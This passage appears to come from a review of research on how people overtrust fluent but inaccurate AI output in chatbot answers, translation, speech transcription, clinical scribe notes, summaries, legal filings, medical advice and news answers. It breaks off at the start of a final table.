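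Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average when a person is more than 50% sure. People with AI had a mean confidence of 73.5, so answering was usually sensible given what they believed, but the belief was mistaken. At the rates in experiment 3, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. People without AI also guessed too much. In experiment 2, their mean confidence with stakes was 37.7, yet they declined only 21% of the questions, perhaps because asking for a confidence rating encourages people to answer.

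None of this measures how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make the AI fail, so they could rule out the possibility that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. They also report that the stronger models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question (what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*) but were frequently right on the other five. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

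The experiments also leave the role of good writing unclear. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But they did not vary the fluency, and they told the model to answer briefly. No group received the same wrong answers in clumsy English or from a human stranger, so any answer might have had much the same effect. They acknowledge that people may simply trust AI, or may find it easier to commit themselves once an answer is in front of them.

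They do cite research on human advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Next to that, the deference to AI looks extreme. The comparison is loose, though, because a person who has already made an estimate can weigh the advice against it, whereas many of these participants had no idea what Monica drives.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave people reasoning problems in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind, and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when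 it was wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments with reasoning problems, as in the film experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that made errors became less accurate but more confident. This happened even under time pressure or when they were paid for right answers. Participants either remembered the film details or didn't, but they could check the answer to a reasoning problem by working through it, so the drop in accuracy is harder to attribute to missing knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues also measured whether people withheld an answer, which Shaw and Nave did not.

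Shaw and Nave's design usefully shows both the benefits and the harms of AI. If those two figures held for a chatbot that was right on half of the problems, its users would still score 5 points higher on average than people without it. "Surrender" is a strong word for what they observed, because someone who decides after thinking that the chatbot is more likely to be right will give the same answer as someone who doesn't think at all.

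### When deferring makes sense

Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a system must be for this to hold. In experiment 3 without stakes, people got 28% right on their own and 11% right with an AI that was nearly always wrong. The estimate assumes that people always follow the AI when it is right, and that without it they would do equally well on the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Access to the AI then raises their accuracy by 72 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 17 when it is wrong, so they do better overall with the AI if it is right more than about a fifth of the time.

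This threshold rises with the penalty for errors. With the 10-cent penalty, the same calculation puts it at about a third. Most current chatbots would still clear both thresholds easily on everyday questions about films. A participant who had learned from such questions that chatbots are usually right could reasonably report a confidence of 76, with no way of knowing that someone had picked these six questions because the AI failed on them.

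This is a strong defence of the participants' general policy, but a weaker one of their individual answers. It explains why someone who doesn't remember the colour of a uniform would accept the AI's answer, but it explains less well why people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. The stakes results suggest that they could have kept more of those correct answers, since just a reminder about 10 cents made people ask the AI less often and get more answers right.

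### Readers who are wary from the start

Some people trust a machine less than a person. In an experiment on nanoparticles in sunscreen with 1,059 participants, people rated a scientist as more trustworthy than an AI chatbot and found the scientist's information more credible. This distrust can affect how readers judge a text only if they know where it came from. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports on a German experiment with a short nutrition text. Labelling the text as AI-written made no meaningful difference to how people rated it, but only about 42% of those who read the labelled version reported that it had mentioned a source. The experiment therefore shows little about how readers respond to a label they have noticed.

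People's existing attitudes may matter more than anything in the answer. In an experiment that let people check a chatbot's answers by searching the web, whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Style had an indirect effect, because people agreed with wrong answers more when the chatbot was warm.

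Overconfidence can also make a source less credible. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a fictional trial. People believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake on a minor point. After that, they found the witness who had been unsure about that point more credible. A chatbot that gives a wrong birth year as firmly as a right one should lose credibility in the same way, but only with users who discover the error.

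## Translation, transcription and summary: fluent output that departs from its source

Readers of a translation, transcript or summary often can't or don't want to check it against its source, although having a source should make errors easier to discover than a chatbot's wrong birth year. People use machine translation because they can't read the original. The reader of a transcript often didn't hear the conversation, and most people who ask for a summary want to avoid opening the document.

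An output can depart from its source by adding something or by leaving something out. Omissions are harder for readers to catch, because an added phrase may look odd but nothing on the page shows that a phrase is missing, as with the museum notice that lost its exception for August. An error rate that combines the two therefore doesn't show how many of the errors are omissions.

### "Good morning"

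In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post in which he had written "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated this as "attack them". According to the newspaper Haaretz, no officer who could read Arabic looked at the post before the arrest. The translation was grammatical, so its wording gave no sign that it might be wrong.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018) mention the arrest in *Fluency Over Adequacy* as a reason to study when people trust a translation. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages. After each one, participants rated their trust in the system, saw a human translation of the passage, and rated their trust again. The first, second, third and fifth translations were good and were the same for everyone. The fourth was also good for 29 people, but it was clumsy for 32 and smooth with the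 wrong meaning for 28.

After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31. After the misleading one, it fell by only 0.21, a change too small to distinguish from that in the group who saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat used a comprehension question to exclude anyone who hadn't been misled, so all 28 people in the misleading group had taken away the wrong meaning. When these 28 saw the human translation, their trust in the machine's version didn't fall (3.00 before, 3.11 after). Some may not have noticed that the two translations disagreed; no question tested whether they had understood the human one.

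This was a pilot study with one passage of each kind and nothing at stake, and a group of 28 is too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. The clumsy passage was also hard to understand. Half of the people who answered the other comprehension questions correctly got the question about this passage wrong, so they had a good reason to trust it less. Still, the people in the misleading group could see a correct translation, which users of machine translation rarely can.

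About 1% of segments (434 of 43,911) in translations entered in a 2016 competition were fluent but misleading. Current language models translate much better than those systems, but they also produce less of the clumsy wording that made people wary in this study.

### When the source is on the screen

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested whether people notice lost content when they can read the source. The researchers, at Lehigh University, had 306 participants use a website called TransLingo. It appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, so that English speakers could compare the original with the result, but the researchers had prepared every output in advance. One version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that prioritized ease of reading. For the other, a researcher restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped.

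Some participants read two simple stories, and others read two passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. In this table, word overlap is the number of content words that occur in both the source and the output, divided by the number that occur in either.

| Source text | Version | Word overlap with source | Average quality rating (1 to 7) |
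|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easier to read | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | More faithful | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Easier to read | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| *Meditations* | More faithful | 0.45 | 5.23 |

For the simple stories, people preferred the more faithful version, so readers don't always favor the more readable text. For the *Meditations*, they showed no reliable preference, although the easier version kept much less of the source. Ratings of trust in the system followed the same pattern.

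*Evaluability* is whether a given user, with the materials at hand, can tell a good output from a bad one. Mao and colleagues describe the result for the *Meditations* as an "evaluability gap", because the ratings did not reflect how much of the source the output had kept, even though the source was on the screen. That is one possible explanation, but participants gave a single rating for overall quality, and some may have noticed that the easier version had cut a great deal of Marcus Aurelius and welcomed the cuts. The two kinds of text differed in genre and period as well as difficulty. The researchers also tested the two versions in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, rather than assigning people to a version at random.

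These participants could read both the source and the output, but people who depend on a translation can read only one, and the system may handle the language badly. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had more than 50 language models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated strongly (r = 0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for training. English makes up 41% of the archive, and Fijian and Dzongkha about 0.0001% each. The gap between languages is narrowing with newer models.

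A round-trip translation test can miss errors, because translating the text back may undo a mistake made in the first translation. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, checked the scores against the judgments of professional annotators. They also asked models whether sentences in each language were grammatical. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model reached 0.36, and the models more often accepted a bad sentence than rejected a good one. Linguists had picked the sentences that models found hardest, so ordinary errors should be easier to catch. But if a hospital or asylum office uses one model to check another's Dzongkha, the checker's approval may be only weak evidence that the text is correct.

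### Sentences written over silence

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. In Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, one part of the network (the encoder) converts the sound into numbers, and another (the decoder) writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder calculates

P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}, a)

where w_t is the next token, the earlier w's are the transcript so far, and a is the encoded sound. This is the formula for a language model with a added. When someone speaks clearly, a makes one word far more likely than the others. When there is only a hum, a contains almost no information about words, so the probabilities depend mainly on what people tend to write. The decoder can end the transcript at any point, but as Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts it, stopping is "exactly what it is worst at".

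A different type of recogniser, called CTC, can more easily write nothing when there is no speech, because it assigns each short slice of sound either a symbol or a blank. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) compared the two designs on recordings of city noises. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of them and the CTC system for 13.52%. Most of Whisper's invented outputs were short, and for 55% of the recordings it wrote only "so". Only the 8.5% of invented outputs longer than five tokens could pass for something a person said.

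In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for such inventions by running 13,140 short clips of recorded interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. About 40% of the clips came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest from a control group. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this nearly correctly both times, but in April it added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Both additions suit a recipe, so a reader of either transcript would have no reason to doubt it.

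About 1.4% of Whisper's transcriptions contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these cases as harmful because they included violence, made-up relationships or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a web address. The transcription of one clip, about Cinderella's dance with the prince, ended with "Thank you for watching!", a phrase that Whisper could have picked up from online videos. The count is probably too low, because the method found only inventions that changed between the two runs.

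Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were a cause, since on average 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. But clips with invented text in their transcripts were only slightly more silent than the others (29% against 26%), so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

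By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips that had led it to invent text still did. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they tested those clips on systems from five other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the other companies, because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed. The conclusion no longer holds in any case, since *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognisers produced text for between 25% and 36% of recordings of noise.

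Whisper's large-v3 version still gets about 4.6 million downloads a month. Zolkepli tested it on clips that contained no speech, and it produced words for 62% of the clips of room noise, 97% of the clips of music and 90% of the clips of other sounds. Counting a lone full stop as output raises all three figures to 100%, and such differences in counting are one reason published rates for the same model differ so much. The 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found is compatible with these figures because their clips consisted mostly of speech. Many services also run a speech detector first, so Whisper never receives the silent parts.

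Developers can instead train a recogniser on recordings without speech, so that it learns to write nothing for them. In Zolkepli's tests, a Malay version of Whisper trained partly in this way wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered 41% of a set of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. It invented less text but omitted more speech, so a test that counted only inventions would have ranked it first.

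Zolkepli got better results by adding recordings of a synthetic voice saying the phrases Whisper tends to hallucinate. The model has to use the sound to determine whether "thank you for watching" belongs in the transcript. The best version produced text for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. On a separate set of real recordings without voices, it still produced text for 48%, down from nearly 100%.

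### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note for the patient's record. The clinician is supposed to check the draft. The system can transcribe speech incorrectly, and it can also introduce errors when it condenses a correct transcript.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis who used an AI scribe in July and August 2024 assessed 356 draft notes from their own consultations, usually on the same day. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes by an AI scribe from the company Suki with notes by physicians. For each of 97 recorded consultations, the scribe wrote one note, and a physician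 with the same recording and transcript wrote another. Two clinicians judged both notes without knowing which was which. Some of the researchers work for Suki.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues counted errors by sentence, across 12,999 sentences that clinicians had checked. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) instead counted the products that made errors. Before approving 20 AI scribes for health-care providers to buy, the province's procurement agency gave each vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes.

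| Study | Unit | With inventions | With omissions | Human notes with inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes | 11.5% | 18% | Not measured |
| Palm and colleagues | Notes | 31% | Not counted | 20% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% | Not reported |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Products | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Not measured |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from their units. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one in a note of 25 sentences would be 1 − 0.9853²⁵, or about 31%. Either percentage could be reported for the same notes, depending on whether the unit is the sentence or the note. The Ontario figures count the products that made an error in at least one of two notes, so they don't measure how often any product makes errors.

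In all three studies that counted both, omissions were more common than inventions. The Ontario products mostly missed details about the patient's mental health. Twelve of the 20 also recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and some notes contained findings that nobody had mentioned, such as "no masses found". In the California study, inventions were more often dangerous than omissions. Physicians thought that 9 of the 41 notes with inventions could lead to serious harm if nobody corrected them, compared with 7 of the 64 with omissions. One draft contained an invented diagnosis of diabetes, and another contained an invented instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

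In Palm and colleagues' study, reviewers found something they considered invented in 31% of the machine scribe's notes, but also in a fifth of the physicians' notes. The physicians' notes scored higher for accuracy (4.13 out of 5, against 3.98), while the scribe's scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80) and organisation. Reviewers preferred the scribe's note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. They could reasonably value a fuller note even if it had slightly more errors, but if they preferred it partly because it was better organised, good presentation made up for invented content.

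UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Raters who did not know who or what had written each note gave the human notes higher scores for every visit, including for thoroughness and organisation. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale.

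Sound quality may explain part of the disagreement. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five staged visits included accented speech, one had both speakers wearing masks, and one had background noise. Palm and colleagues left out recordings that were too poor to transcribe. However, at least one of the staged visits had none of these difficulties, and the clinicians' notes scored higher there too. The products also differed, so neither study settles how a typical scribe compares with a typical clinician.

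CP24 (2026) reported that Stephen Crawford, Ontario's minister responsible for procurement, responded to the audit by saying that doctors make the final decisions. Doctors are better placed to catch errors than most readers of machine output, because they were in the room. They are likely to notice the wrong drug, but noticing that a remark about anxiety is missing takes more effort. In the California study, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes untouched. That doesn't prove carelessness, since about two-thirds of the notes they assessed had no faults to correct. But an error the doctor misses stays in the record, and the next clinician to read it has no recording to compare it with.

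### Summaries that claim more than their source

A summary has to leave things out, so an omission matters only if it removes something important or changes the meaning of what remains. For example, removing "mild" from "The drug reduced night-time coughing in most adults with mild asthma" leaves a shorter sentence that still reads well, but it now covers people with severe asthma, whom the trial may never have included. Shortening it further to "The drug reduces night-time coughing in asthma" makes it even easier to read, but also extends the claim to children, drops the patients whom the drug didn't help, and turns a report of one trial's results into a prediction.

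A summary can be unfaithful even when nearly every word of it appears in the source, because an omission can make a claim broader than the source supports. Counting inventions and omissions separately can therefore miss this kind of error.

Mao and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who studied how often this happens by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the summaries left out limits on who or what a finding applied to, put past results in the present tense, or turned findings into recommendations. Most of the models broadened the claims, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

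Human summaries also contained broad generalisations, but the odds were nearly five times as high for the machine summaries (an odds ratio of 4.85). The ratio of frequencies is smaller. For example, if people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that machines did so in about 35%, or 3.5 times as often. The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them.

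More recent evidence suggests that models now invent little when they summarise but still leave out a good deal. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which physicians reviewed 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two summaries contained invented details and 25 left something out, though only one had an error that could cause moderate harm. The study did not include summaries written by people, who also leave things out.

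Omissions may be harder to eliminate than inventions because checking for them requires judgment. A person or a program can find inventions by checking each sentence of a summary against the source, but finding omissions requires someone to decide which parts of the source mattered, and two physicians may disagree about that. Mao and colleagues warn that training could make the problem worse. If raters choose whichever output seems better overall, without separately checking what it kept, training on their choices may reward the model for cutting qualifiers.

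## Legal, medical and news answers the user cannot easily check

Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal deadline, a headache or yesterday's vote has no source document to check the answer against, as the reader of a summary usually does, and often asks because they don't know enough to judge the answer. They could usually settle the question through a law library, a clinic or a newsroom, but the three fields differ in how much work that takes and in whether anyone other than the user will do it.

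### An invented case

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. In 2023, ChatGPT gave a lawyer a citation to a decision it had made up, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)." The citation is correctly formatted. It points to page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and to a 2019 decision by a real court, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. ChatGPT also supplied text for the decision that named three real judges, two from that court and one from another. In the invented decision, a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing an airline, which was the ruling the lawyer needed.

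The invented Varghese decision fitted the lawyer's argument so well because he had asked ChatGPT for cases that supported it. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the federal judge's ruling on the episode, reproduces his requests. He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. A legal database might have returned nothing. ChatGPT had learned what citations look like, but no pattern would let it work out the right volume and page numbers. The citation it gave for Varghese belongs to J.D. v. Azar, a decision by a different court.

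### From filing to discovery

In Mata v. Avianca, Roberto Mata sued the airline because a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, practised in New York's state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document on 1 March without reading any of the decisions it cited. LoDuca later testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors.

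Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they found did not support the points made. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. These looked like court decisions, but a careful reading showed that they were inconsistent. The Varghese text begins with a claim over one man's death, then turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and changes, without explanation, the type of bankruptcy he filed for. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

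In May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be punished, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and got the answer that it "does indeed exist". The lawyers admitted the truth on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and did not accept that ChatGPT had simply fooled them. Schwartz had looked for the full text of Varghese, failed to find it, and relied on the case anyway. The convincing form of the citations helps explain how they got into the filing, but it explains much less about why the lawyers kept defending them.

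Opposing lawyers look for errors in court filings. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case, the other side reported invented citations and quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief in January 2026. Errors can last longer in a document that no opponent sees. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a decision by England's Crown Prosecution Service to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of the decision cited a nonexistent 2024 case, R v J, three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the prosecutor compiled the record in April, and the child's lawyers found the error only after receiving it in October. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. The judgment does not mention AI, and the judges ruled that the error did not affect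 the outcome.

### What 2,334 cases measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

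Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, along with some cases in which this was only alleged. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the total cannot be turned into an error rate.

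Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee told the Guardian that there could be far more, since many lower court decisions are never published. Both could be right, since the cases could be rare among all filings and still far outnumber those on the published record.

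Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 recorded for the final quarter by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, because a system that searches real records is less likely to invent a case. But the count would also fall if errors had become harder for courts to spot. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

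### Real cases, wrong law

The corrected brief in Leiske v. Kidd shows why these errors are harder to deal with. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed it a day after the other side complained. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge's order of 1 July, Will (2026) found that the correction had removed the quotation marks around invented statements of law but kept the statements. The brief still cited a 2002 decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a personal stake in line with its interests. Perconti is about using corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. The lawyers had correctly insisted that their authorities "are real", so finding the error required reading the case as well as looking up the citation.

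Legal publishers sell research tools meant to keep language models from making things up. These tools search a database of real law and pass the most relevant documents to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested 2024 versions of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. By this definition, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives that range for such systems.

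Retrieval can still fail in several ways. The search may find a case that shares the question's vocabulary but comes from the wrong court or concerns a different rule. The model may present a party's argument as the court's conclusion, or miss a later decision that overruled the case. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, a tool wrongly attributed a provision to the federal bankruptcy rules. They also asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but one product answered as if she had dissented and added further false information.

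The link beside each sentence makes such an answer look checked. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult or contained a false premise, so a lawyer's ordinary queries should produce fewer errors. Both publishers have since changed their products.

A newer test by the legal AI company Harvey examined whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A concession can lose the case even if it is entirely accurate. A judge has no duty to notice it, and the opponent, who would have caught an invented case, has good reason not to mention it.

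### A good diagnosis that does not reach the patient

A medical answer can name the wrong illness, or it can contain only correct statements but omit the symptom that should send someone to hospital. Medicine also has the widest gap between how well a system performs in tests and how much it helps the people who use it.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

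In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. They asked participants what might be wrong and which of five responses was appropriate, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

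| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models identified nearly every case on their own. But people who used them chose the right level of care about as often as a control group using a search engine, and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

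When people described the case in their own words, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, down from 95%. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's opening message left out necessary information that a doctor would have asked for. Two other users described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

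About 70 of every 100 users saw a relevant condition on their screen, but fewer than 35 put one in their final answer, so the larger loss came after the chatbots had replied. The chatbots typically offered two or more possibilities, of which only about a third were correct. Users had to choose among them, though anyone who could do that reliably would have had less need to ask.

The Microsoft and Oxford-led results are compatible, because MAI-DxO chose its own questions and the simulated case answered them. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, it got better results than real people did, so success with simulated patients is a poor guide to success with the public. Their study is also limited because participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The chatbots date from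 2024, and current ones know more medicine. A more accurate model should list fewer wrong possibilities, but it will help with missing details only if it asks for them, and only a trial with people can measure that.

### Why poor medical answers pass

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers on an online service, and GPT-3 had generated the rest, which physicians sorted into accurate and inaccurate. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the inaccurate machine answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow advice that could have harmed them or led them to seek unnecessary care.

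The study used GPT-3, which is far behind the systems people now consult, so its results don't show how often medical answers are wrong today. Its finding about readers is less likely to be out of date, because a better model doesn't make laypeople better at recognising a bad answer. However, participants were reporting what they would do about someone else's question. People might rely less on an answer about their own body, particularly if the advice is unpleasant.

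Many people now read machine-written medical answers without choosing to consult a chatbot, because search engines place them above the results. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Google sometimes showed both an AI Overview, written by a language model, and a featured snippet, extracted from a web page. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained any medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

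Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. Two inconsistent answers cannot both be fully right, but the audit did not establish which one was wrong, and an answer about what to pack for the hospital needs no warning. The low figure for snippets also suggests that missing warnings were already a problem in short answers before language models wrote them.

Individual errors can be serious. *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice* (The Guardian, 2026) reports that one overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said patients should do the opposite, because those who cannot keep their weight up may be unable to tolerate treatment. The overview's advice is easy to believe because it is good advice for many other people. Another overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age or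 sex, which could persuade someone with liver disease that they were well. The newspaper was looking for bad answers, so its examples cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

### News answers and their sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of news answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged about 3,000 responses from mid-2025 for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether they separated opinion from fact or added a slant that the source did not have.

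| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% |

Reports of the study often give only the 45% figure, which readers may take as the share of false answers. However, it also includes answers that get every fact right but credit the wrong broadcaster. Since 31% of responses had sourcing problems, 20% had accuracy problems, and 45% had a significant issue of any kind, at least 6% must have had both sourcing and accuracy problems. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its responses. A press release by the EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing.

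Some accuracy errors were out-of-date answers. When asked who the Pope was, several assistants named Francis, who had died weeks earlier. Most readers would catch that error, but they would have more trouble with an old answer about a recently amended law, which is just as well written and was true until recently. Sourcing errors include invented links and claims that an outlet reported something it did not. Journalists at the outlet could spot such an error at once, but they never see the answer. Readers are less inclined to question a sentence with a broadcaster's name beside it, and few follow the link. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

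The journalists were well qualified to judge answers about their own reporting, but their employers have an interest in the result. The EBU and its members use the study to press regulators for action against AI companies. Even so, the EBU and BBC describe progress in their full report. On the BBC's own questions, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

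The partners were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no 2026 repeat has appeared yet. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still relies on the 45% figure. It also reports that 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news by then. Because the assistants have changed considerably since mid-2025, the 45% figure should not be applied to the current versions.

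A smaller test from August 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did. The test measured only resistance to false premises, which is one part of what the broadcasters tested, but it compared chatbots with search engines, which their study did not. People who give up chatbots for news will probably use a search engine instead, which may serve them worse.

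### What a check costs

Evaluability depends on the error as much as on the field. In this table, the last column describes what can happen if nobody notices.

| Error | What the user must do to find it | Who else might find it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
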